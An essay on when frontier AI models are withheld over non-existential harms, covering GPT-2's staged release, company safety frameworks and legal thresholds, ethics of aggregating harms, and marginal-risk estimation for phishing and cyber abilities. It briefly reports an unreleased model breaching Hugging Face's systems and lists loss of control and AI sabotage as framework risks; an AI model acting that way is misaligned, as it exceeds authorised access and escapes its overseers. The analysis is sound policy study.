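# Non-Existential Harms as Grounds for Withholding Frontier AI Models from Release

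## Release options and levels of harm

The non-existential harms of artificial intelligence are those that humanity survives. They range from the theft of one person's savings using a cloned voice to a cyberattack that kills thousands. Such harms are one reason a company may withhold a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Withholding a model means keeping it, or one of its abilities, from some or all outside users, temporarily or permanently. Opponents usually reply that someone else will soon publish something similar, and that closed models do researchers and the public more harm than good. Much of this argument dates from 2019, when the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI held back a text generator called GPT-2.

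### The range of release options

Release means making a model usable by people outside the company that built it. It is easy to think of this as a yes-or-no decision. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, laid out six levels of access instead: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. Each step towards openness lets more outsiders audit and study a system, and leaves the developer with less control over its use. Regrouped slightly, the main options are these:

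| Option | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls | Early example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Read whatever the company publishes | Everything | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gated access | Use the model on the company's servers, after vetting | Who gets in, for what purpose, and for how long | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Staged release | Use more, or larger, versions at each step | The steps not yet taken | GPT-2 |
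| Hosted public access | Use the model through a website or app | Filters, monitoring, bans, withdrawal | ChatGPT |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model's parameters | Almost nothing | BLOOM, a multilingual model from over 1,000 researchers |

The rows overlap because staged release is a timetable that a company can apply to any kind of access. Gating is also a separate choice in Solaiman's scheme. A developer can vet the people who download a model as well as those who use it online, although vetting works poorly for downloads because recipients can pass the files on. A model's weights can also leak before their planned release. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

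The usual argument for staged release is that it gives people time to test a model and prepare for its misuse. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users, so that auditors among them could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes the fullest case for keeping models on company servers. A trained model is both a file that people can copy and alter and a tool that they can use. Structured access gives users the tool without the file. It needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may do what with the model, through either its design or the sign-up procedure. For example, a company that does not want its model to make medical diagnoses can remove medicine from the training data or turn away customers who want diagnoses.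 Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by retraining the model or building their own copy.

Shevlane considers publishing only part of the information a poor substitute, because users then know either too little to use the model at all or enough to use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot prone to offensive replies. Its makers published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but anyone could find a replacement online.

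Server-based access also lets a company withhold one ability and release the rest. Google's image-analysis service, for instance, recognised the faces of only a fixed set of celebrities, and Google limited which customers could use that feature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes filtering sexual content out of training data as an increasingly effective barrier to fake intimate images. A company can also check users' locations and ages to exclude an age group or a country whose laws forbid some output. However, a company can't always remove one ability without affecting others. Solaiman points out that a filter may be unable to tell sexual content from other nudity, or consensual images from non-consensual ones.

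### Three levels of harm

Everyday harm affects individuals or groups, for example through fraud, loss of privacy or biased treatment. It can affect many people, but no single event is a catastrophe. Catastrophic harm is a single event that causes mass deaths or very large losses but that humanity survives. Several AI companies quantify this level in their safety policies. Existential harm is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Non-existential harm consists of everyday and catastrophic harm.

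Suppose criminals use a model to break into one hospital's computers, operations stop for a week, and several patients die. This harm counts as "everyday" because it stays within one group of people, though the word is uncomfortable here. If the same attack closed hospitals across a country at once and thousands died, the harm would be catastrophic. The model's ability might be identical in both cases, so a developer cannot determine the level of harm from a capability test alone.

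A nationwide wave of fraud poses a different problem for the scheme. If a million households lose $2,000 each, the total is $2 billion, more than many natural disasters cost, but the wave counts as everyday harm because no single theft is a catastrophe. Someone who cares about totals may reasonably ask why it should weigh less than one catastrophe of the same size, and much of the disagreement about withholding models is over that question.

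An election influence campaign is harder still to place. It works through many small acts of persuasion, which suggests everyday harm, but an election is a single event whose result can be difficult to undo. There is some reason to start by classing it as everyday harm, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found good laboratory evidence that AI can change people's beliefs but judged that real-world manipulation, though documented, is not yet widespread. A campaign that set off mass killing would be catastrophic, and one that somehow permanently ended self-government everywhere would be existential.

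### Misuse, malfunction and ordinary use

Harms at every level also differ in their cause. Misuse is deliberate use of a model to hurt others, as when a fraudster clones an executive's voice to authorise a transfer. Malfunction occurs when a model invents a fact, writes faulty code or gives bad advice to someone who asked in good faith. Harm can also come from ordinary use of a product that works as its maker intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, and studies in which products tuned to hold users' attention, including some companion apps, fostered psychological dependence.

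The cause of a harm affects which kind of withholding could help. Vetting keeps out some fraudsters, but it doesn't protect honest users from wrong advice. More testing before release would help them, as would a model that declines the task. Vetting and testing both do little about dependence, which harms users who are happy with the product. An age limit or the removal of a feature looks more promising there. Bias can have more than one cause, since a model that treats two groups differently may be failing at its task or may be reproducing its training data as its makers designed it to.

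### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The company had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Given a few lines, it could continue them for a page or more, fairly coherently if the user tried several times. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) named four malicious uses the company could foresee: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam or phishing. All four are everyday harms in the sense above. OpenAI published the smallest version, withheld the larger ones along with the training data and training code, and called the decision an experiment.

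Fear of GPT-2 itself was only part of OpenAI's motive for withholding it. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews, including some with staff who had alarmed their colleagues with fake news about Brexit generated on their laptops. They described the decision as partly symbolic. They expected much stronger models within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to holding things back before it became urgent. They had also noticed a Google blog post that listed long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a similar system, and they wanted to frame the discussion first.

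In May OpenAI announced that it would release the model in stages. The dates and sizes below come from *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company's final report on the episode. OpenAI's first announcements gave slightly lower figures for the smaller models.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version public | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
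| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a template agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | The final report and a detector for GPT-2's text |

Between release stages, OpenAI watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse, mostly just after the press coverage in February, but found very few explicit plans and no one sharing malicious code. Those who discussed misuse showed little technical skill. In November, OpenAI said it had seen ["no strong evidence of misuse so far"](#).

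Solaiman and colleagues conceded that the monitoring could not detect activity by governments or sophisticated criminals, and several governments had experimented with such models. The monitoring also could not show whether the danger had been small all along or the delay had helped.

Partner studies were less reassuring about what the model could do. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing and got consistent propaganda for each. In a Cornell study, readers rated the credibility of GPT-2's news stories at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small gain between the last two as a reason to publish the full model, since it would add little to what was already public. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text,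 but in August the company had estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

Meanwhile, other people were building similar models. In June a German undergraduate, Connor Leahy, announced that he had replicated the full model and would publish it. OpenAI staff talked to him but did not change his mind. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, then argued that GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless but that a habit of caution would matter later, and Leahy gave up the plan. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original. On 22 August two Brown University students published a full-size model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied, and stresses that the two had no previous experience in language modelling. The software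 company Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September.

Shevlane judged the staged release a partial success. He estimated that about four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded a comparable model, and several companies, including Hugging Face and AI21, held back their own models in the meantime. An OpenAI staff member told him that the spread of similar models contributed to the November decision.

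Critics had objected from the start. Some researchers saw a publicity stunt and pointed out that GPT-2 beat the previous record on one standard test by only 0.8 points. Rowan Zellers, who led work on a rival fake-news generator called Grover, thought the real danger was keeping the large model from researchers who could build defences. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, distinguished destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, which society has to restrict, from deceptive ones such as Photoshop, which lose most of their power once everyone knows about them. He would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* answered that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

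Zhang's argument applies better to propaganda than to some other harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that sexual abuse imagery of children does damage even when every viewer knows that a machine made it. Publicity also hasn't taught people to recognise machine text. In one study the report cites, participants mistook a later OpenAI model for a human 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. Zhang was counting on general wariness, which is harder to measure than the ability to recognise machine text.

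OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through its own servers, and Solaiman found that closed or limited release of language models became more common after GPT-2. The 2019 dispute over GPT-2 centered on three criteria that apply to any release decision. Severity is how bad the harm would be and how many people it would reach. Added harm, which researchers call marginal risk, is how much more harm people could do with the model than with other tools they already have. Reversibility is whether the developer can withdraw the model if releasing it proves to be a mistake, which is impossible once the weights are public.

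## Why company safety frameworks set everyday harms aside

Before they test a particular model, most large AI developers have already decided how severe a harm must be for their safety policy to cover it. Each has published such a policy, usually called a frontier AI framework, which names a few dangers and describes how capable a model can become in those areas before the company must add safeguards or withhold it. Nearly all of these frameworks leave out fraud, privacy loss and biased treatment. A company can still withhold a model that would be too useful to fraudsters, but its framework does not require this.

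*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, gives the fullest defence of the short lists. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so this is the companies' own account of what they do. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023, and more than a dozen developers had one by June 2025.

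A framework usually works in two steps. The company first tests whether the model has an ability that could lead to disaster without extra protection, such as guiding a beginner through the production of a known biological weapon. If the model does, the company judges whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. If they don't, it delays the release, restricts it or stops further training. Before either step, the company uses its definition of severe harm to choose which abilities to test for, and it doesn't put other abilities through this process.

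### The case for a short list

The Forum recommends frameworks for risks that share four features: heightened marginal risk, severity and scale, a credible pathway to extreme harm, and sudden or irreversible effects.

The marginal risk requirement excludes models that are no more useful to an attacker than a search engine. In the Forum's example, a model would meet it by letting low-skilled people build chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could build before. Everyday harms can meet it just as easily. A teenager who has never edited a photograph can now make a convincing fake nude of a classmate, which used to take a specialist. Whether a harm meets the requirement depends heavily on which year's tools a company uses as its baseline, but that is true of both everyday and catastrophic harms.

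Severity rules out more harms. The Forum reserves frameworks for severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. Governments draw similar lines. Britain's National Risk Register, for example, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. Sorting risks this way lets a company match its effort to the harm each could cause. But fraud can cost tens of billions too. The Forum's wording doesn't limit the figure to one event, so enough fraud would qualify, and the Forum needs another reason to leave it out.

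A pathway is credible if someone can trace how the model's ability would lead to the harm. The Forum accepts unlikely pathways because the possible damage is so large, and it admits that developers have limited evidence about them. This is lenient toward speculative harms, given that the list excludes harms with many documented victims. For example, a 1% chance of a $50 billion attack has an expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) of $500 million. A wave of fraud certain to cost $1.2 billion is worse by that measure.

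One reply is that companies can learn from fraud as it happens, whereas frameworks exist to prepare for things that haven't happened yet. Another is that a society may reasonably pay extra to avoid a disaster it would struggle to recover from, as people do when they insure a house. Those are good reasons to plan for catastrophes, but they don't explain why fraud should have no threshold.

The Forum's argument therefore depends mostly on speed and irreversibility. It argues that extreme harms typically come with too little warning for a developer to react. Nobody can recall an engineered virus, whereas a company can respond to the first thousand victims of a new scam by changing its filters before the scam reaches the next hundred thousand. Individual victims of everyday harms can also suffer irreversible losses, since savings sent to a fraudster abroad seldom come back and nobody can delete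 every copy of an intimate image. The Forum's argument still holds because it concerns the total amount of harm, which a company can limit if it watches how people use the model, notices the pattern and can still change something in time. A company that has published the weights has given up most of that control, whatever the type of harm.

The Forum adds that the methods of safety engineering suit these extreme risks better because most governments recognise them, while culture may shape how people see other risks. The point about culture is fair for disputes over offensive language or political bias, but much less so for fraud and sexual images of children, which are crimes almost everywhere.

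The companies' most practical reason for setting everyday harms aside is that they deal with them elsewhere. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves them to the company's Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers to a wider "safety stack" that covers many less severe harms. These measures may prevent a good deal of damage when a model runs on the company's own servers. But a usage policy is a set of rules for customers. The company can ban a fraudster under it, but the policy typically sets no amount of fraud at which the company would withhold its next model.

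### The thresholds

OpenAI has two frameworks with very different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties, sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. When OpenAI (2026) published this second framework on 28 May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

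The lower threshold follows California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human supervision; or escaping the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's figures include deaths but not serious injuries. The company presents them as an example of the risks it covers, so the omission may matter little in practice.

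Statutes resemble company policy because they drew on it. Company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

Anthropic gives no general figure for "catastrophic risk". It uses the term for the worst harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and handles SB 53's numbers in separate documents. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons is more concrete and concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest version when Anthropic (2026) updated its page on 2 December. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Its third version, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation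 to the risks it covers.

| Framework or law | Level of harm | Areas covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that speeds up AI research |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
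| California: SB 53, in force January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property loss, from a single incident | Help with weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; escape from control |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | No general figure | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Harm "at severe scale" | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misaligned models |

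A company can't test directly for thousands of deaths, so it tests for abilities that could lead to them. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, and safeguards must then also apply during development. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, that Astra was its first model to reach Critical.

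### How persuasion left OpenAI's list

OpenAI's first framework also tracked persuasion. The company stopped tracking it on 15 April 2025, in the same revision that introduced five criteria for tracking an ability. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible in that form without frontier AI) and either instantaneous or beyond remedy. All of these except measurability closely match the Forum's features. The measurability criterion makes it harder for harms to qualify if they depend on how millions of people react to a model over months.

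OpenAI said it removed persuasion risks from its safety framework because they didn't fit its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of them need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling the origin of pictures and videos. The company kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and continued to investigate influence operations.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He argued that a company can still have duties of its own when a problem needs a response from society. He pointed to the highest persuasion level in the framework's first version, at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model could plausibly cause harm on the scale OpenAI cares about, for example if someone used it on military officers or power grid staff. Ordinary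 election propaganda is a weaker case, because its effects are hard to express in deaths or dollars.

A year later, European law brought manipulation back into OpenAI's safety documents. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, so OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers it. OpenAI has set capability tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

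In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after an unreleased model breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and early tests suggested that Astra might be at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the current framework dated from 2023. The changes described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern security, monitoring and alignment during training, and none would extend the framework to everyday harms.

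### Can many small losses equal one large one?

Suppose 5,000 separate gangs use a newly released model to defraud two million people of $600 each. The losses total $1.2 billion, which is more than the $1 billion threshold in SB 53, but they don't count because the threshold applies to a single incident and each gang took only $240,000. If a model carried out a cyberattack unsupervised and cost one bank $1.1 billion, that would count, although it did $100 million less damage. If a single model had run the whole fraud unsupervised, a court might treat it as one incident, because the statute's list of crimes includes theft by false pretences.

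Some philosophers would defend ignoring widespread everyday harms on principle. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment has fallen on a man in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The match has an hour to run, and his injury won't get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many millions are watching. On his theory, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person can object to a rule only on their own behalf. Each viewer can therefore complain only about missing 15 minutes of football, and can't add other viewers' complaints to their own.

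On this view, no victim of the fraud has a complaint larger than $600, while a patient who dies because an attack shut down a hospital has a far greater one. If the company could prevent only the fraud or the death, Scanlon's reasoning favours preventing the death.

But $600 is a bigger loss than part of a football match, and for a household without savings it can mean missing the rent. Scanlon was open to letting numbers count when the lesser harm is still serious compared with the greater one. Alex Voorhoeve developed that idea in "How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?" (2014), arguing that smaller claims add up only if each is large enough to be relevant when compared with the strongest competing claim. On this view, no number of $600 losses outweighs a death, though enough of them could outweigh one person's loss of a few thousand dollars.

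Alastair Norcross rejects any such cut-off. In "Comparing Harms: Headaches and Human Lives" (1997), he considers a chain of harms that begins with one death. Most people would agree that a slightly lesser harm to a great many people is worse than that death, and that a still lesser harm to many more people is worse again. After enough steps the harm is a mild headache, so if "worse than" is transitive, some number of headaches is worse than one death. He adds that we already accept a similar trade-off on the roads, where a lower speed limit would save lives but we keep the higher one because it's convenient for millions of drivers.

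A follower of Scanlon can answer that the speed limit is acceptable for another reason, namely that each driver runs a tiny risk in return for the convenience. Johann Frick's "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) defends judging risky policies this way, by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. In the fraud example, if the two million victims are spread evenly over 300 million people, each person has a 1 in 150 chance of losing $600, an expected loss of $4. Many people would accept that in exchange for a useful model. If the fraudsters target only 10 million elderly people, the chance is 1 in 5 and the expected loss is $120, and many of those people may never use the model. On Frick's approach, the release could therefore be justifiable to most of the population but not to the group the fraudsters target.

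None of these positions justifies the line that SB 53 draws, because the statute already adds small losses together when they have a single cause. If a model acting without supervision took $1,100 from each of a million bank accounts in one attack, the total would pass $1 billion and the risk of such an attack would count as catastrophic, even though each victim would have lost about as much as in an ordinary scam. The statute can also leave large losses uncounted. If a model's bad medical advice contributed to one death a week, Scanlon would give each of the year's 52 deaths full weight, but the statute would not count them because no single incident connects them.

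The better defence of the single-incident rule is practical. A single large event is easier to trace to a particular model than thousands of small ones, and dispersed harm usually gives a company time to respond. These reasons support a slower procedure for dispersed harms that relies more on evidence gathered after release. Setting no threshold for them is harder to justify, unless the company's other policies would lead it to withhold a model that caused enough of them.

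### Proposals for wider thresholds

The Forum accepts that companies shouldn't decide alone how much risk is tolerable. It wants that decision to involve public debate and a wide range of people, and it expects frameworks to cover new areas as evidence improves.

Deepika Raman, Nada Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley proposed a longer list, with eight categories of risk, in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They built on a promise 16 companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Three of the categories, weapons, cyberattacks and model autonomy, are familiar from the company frameworks. The other five are persuasion and manipulation, deception, toxicity, discrimination, and socioeconomic disruption. The researchers acknowledge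 that data are scarce but recommend setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now, arguing that preventing intolerable outcomes is better than repairing them.

Discrimination is a useful test of the idea because it meets some of the companies' own criteria. It is plausible, and testers can measure it, for example by giving a model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing its ratings. Its severity is harder to judge because it depends on how people use the model. A small gap in ratings matters a great deal if thousands of employers use the model to screen applicants, but hardly at all if people use it to write poems. A developer releasing a general-purpose model can't know in advance how common each use will be. A threshold for discrimination would therefore make more sense for particular uses. The company could release the model but bar customers from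 using it for hiring or lending until it met the threshold.

European law goes further than California's. The AI Act defines systemic risk to include large-scale effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its Code of Practice tells companies to look for risks beyond the four it names, and mentions privacy and non-discrimination among the things to consider. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which also serves as its public summary under the Code, currently lists only those four.

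Lawmakers could also keep the $1 billion threshold but apply it to a year's losses from one kind of misuse instead of a single incident. The losses of the two million fraud victims would then exceed it. But someone would have to estimate how much of the fraud would have happened without the model, and the total would be known only after release. Such a threshold could make a company restrict a model it still hosts or delay the next one, but it couldn't prevent the release that caused the losses.

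## How much harm a release adds

The marginal risk of a release is the harm to expect if the company releases the model, minus the harm to expect if it doesn't. As a formula:

*marginal risk = E(H | release) − E(H | no release)*

Here H is the total harm over some period, such as a year, and E is its expected value. Both sides of the subtraction include criminals' existing tools and the existing defences. Fraudsters can use a model in thousands of scams and its marginal risk can still be near zero, if they would otherwise have used something just as good. Marginal risk can be negative when a model helps defenders more than attackers.

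*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) breaks the estimate of added harm into six steps. The paper addresses deliberate misuse of open-weight models, but the steps work for hosted models too.

### Phishing emails in six steps

A phishing email impersonates a bank, an employer or a delivery company to get the reader's password or money. The first step in estimating how much harm a release would add is to specify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. For example, the attackers might be small gangs with poor English and no programming skills who want to rob the customers of British banks. They would use the model to look up each target, write the email and answer any replies.

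The second step is to estimate the existing risk and the third is to list the existing defences. In this invented example, the gangs already send 100 million emails a year, using templates, translation software and older models. Spam filters stop 95 million of them. Of the 5 million that arrive, one in 1,000 costs its recipient $1,000, so the gangs steal $5 million a year.

In the fourth step, the assessor looks for evidence that the new model would change this. If its more personal emails fool one reader in 500, losses double to $10 million. Kapoor and colleagues point out that filters catch phishing emails whether a person or a machine wrote them, so better prose doesn't necessarily get more emails through, though it may still fool more of the people who read them. Fred Heiding and colleagues tested this on 101 people in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated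 Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). About 54% clicked the link in emails that an AI system had researched and written, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for generic spam. AI would therefore greatly help a gang that had no skilled con artist, but add little for one that did.

The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could respond. Say the banks start holding first payments to new recipients, which prevents 30% of the losses. The gangs then steal $7 million with the model's help, $2 million more than before. But if the banks would have introduced the hold anyway, the gangs would have stolen only $3.5 million without the model, so the model's marginal risk is $3.5 million. Assessors can easily miss this because they tend to compare losses after a release with current losses, when they should compare them with the losses expected over the same period without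 the release.

Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions, since the estimate can depend heavily on a single guess. If the emails fooled one reader in 250 instead of one in 500, the gangs would steal $14 million despite the payment hold, and the added harm would be $9 million instead of $2 million.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. One was Julian Hazell's *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models* (2023), which used OpenAI's models to write personal emails to more than 600 British members of parliament for a fraction of a cent each. They judged that it covered the threat but not existing defences, evidence of marginal risk or uncertainties. Hazell showed that the emails were cheap to write, but not that they would increase anyone's financial losses.

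### Fixed and moving baselines

The hardest part of calculating how much harm a release adds is deciding what the world would look like without it. The comparison can use a fixed baseline, such as the tools that existed before a certain year, or a moving baseline of everything available on the day of the release, including rivals' latest models.

The two comparisons can lead to very different conclusions about the same model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and about the same as leading open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. The release therefore added very little compared with those open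 models. But the change was large compared with the tools of a few years earlier, because the best models in the test came within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

Small additions also accumulate. Suppose an everyday harm costs $100 million a year, and ten companies in turn release models that each raise it by 5%:

| Release | Yearly harm, $ million | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the start |
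|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 105.0 | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 110.3 | 5% | 10% |
| 5th | 127.6 | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 162.9 | 5% | 63% |

Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each release raises the level of harm by 5%. A rule against any release that adds more than 10% would allow all ten if each is compared with the level just before it (a moving baseline). If each is compared with the level before the first release (a fixed baseline), the rule would stop the second, which brings the total rise to 10.25%. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that releases which each look acceptable can compound this way.

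The second company can fairly reply that it didn't cause the first 5%. If a rival is about to release a similar model, a fixed baseline makes the company hold back and lose customers without preventing any harm. Uren (2026) similarly argued in a Lawfare cybersecurity newsletter that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Anthropic's restricted model Mythos moot. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly announce that it is relaxing them.

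The reply that the harm would have happened anyway is correct by the definition of marginal risk, which counts only added harm. But every developer can use it as an excuse at the same time. If two companies have equivalent models and each will release if the other does, each can say that its own release adds nothing, although together they cause all of the harm. Derek Parfit described the same mistake in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither shooter made a difference to whether he died. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

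The reply also assumes that the rival's release comes immediately and doesn't depend on what the company does. If the substitute arrives six months later, withholding the phishing model above would still save its victims about $1 million. Rivals also sometimes follow a company's restraint, as when several held back their own text generators after OpenAI withheld GPT-2. A company deciding about a single model should therefore use a moving baseline, but also count the harm avoided during the delay and any effect on its rivals. For a government that can set rules for all ten companies, the relevant figure is the 63%, and there is no reason to accept the second company's excuse.

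### How long withholding keeps an ability scarce

Open-weight models are the substitutes that matter most, because users can remove their safeguards. Researchers estimate how far these models trail the best closed ones by taking the best open model's test score and finding when closed models scored about the same.

Epoch AI, a research institute, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six months if the open model had to score strictly higher. An earlier Epoch estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

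These figures may understate how far open models lag. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their makers tune them more heavily to public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The leading companies also have models they haven't released.

The lag changes from day to day. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed and no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

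Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for cyberattacks separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models four months older. The second test was an attack on a simulated company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The simulated network had no staff defending it, so the second test is more useful for comparing models than for predicting whether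 they could successfully attack a well-defended company.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch's own estimate, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

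These results suggest that Uren's argument was premature. A month after he made it, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found a wide gap between Kimi K3, the newest open model, and the best closed ones. On the 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 managed none. However, Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts, and its successor reached the level of Mythos 5 within months.

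On this evidence, withholding a model with new hacking abilities keeps those abilities scarce for roughly half a year. The delay could be longer if rivals learn partly by studying a released model's answers, because withholding the model prevents that. Half a year is useful if defenders can repair a good share of the affected software in that time. Withholding matters much less for phishing, because older open models already write convincing emails.

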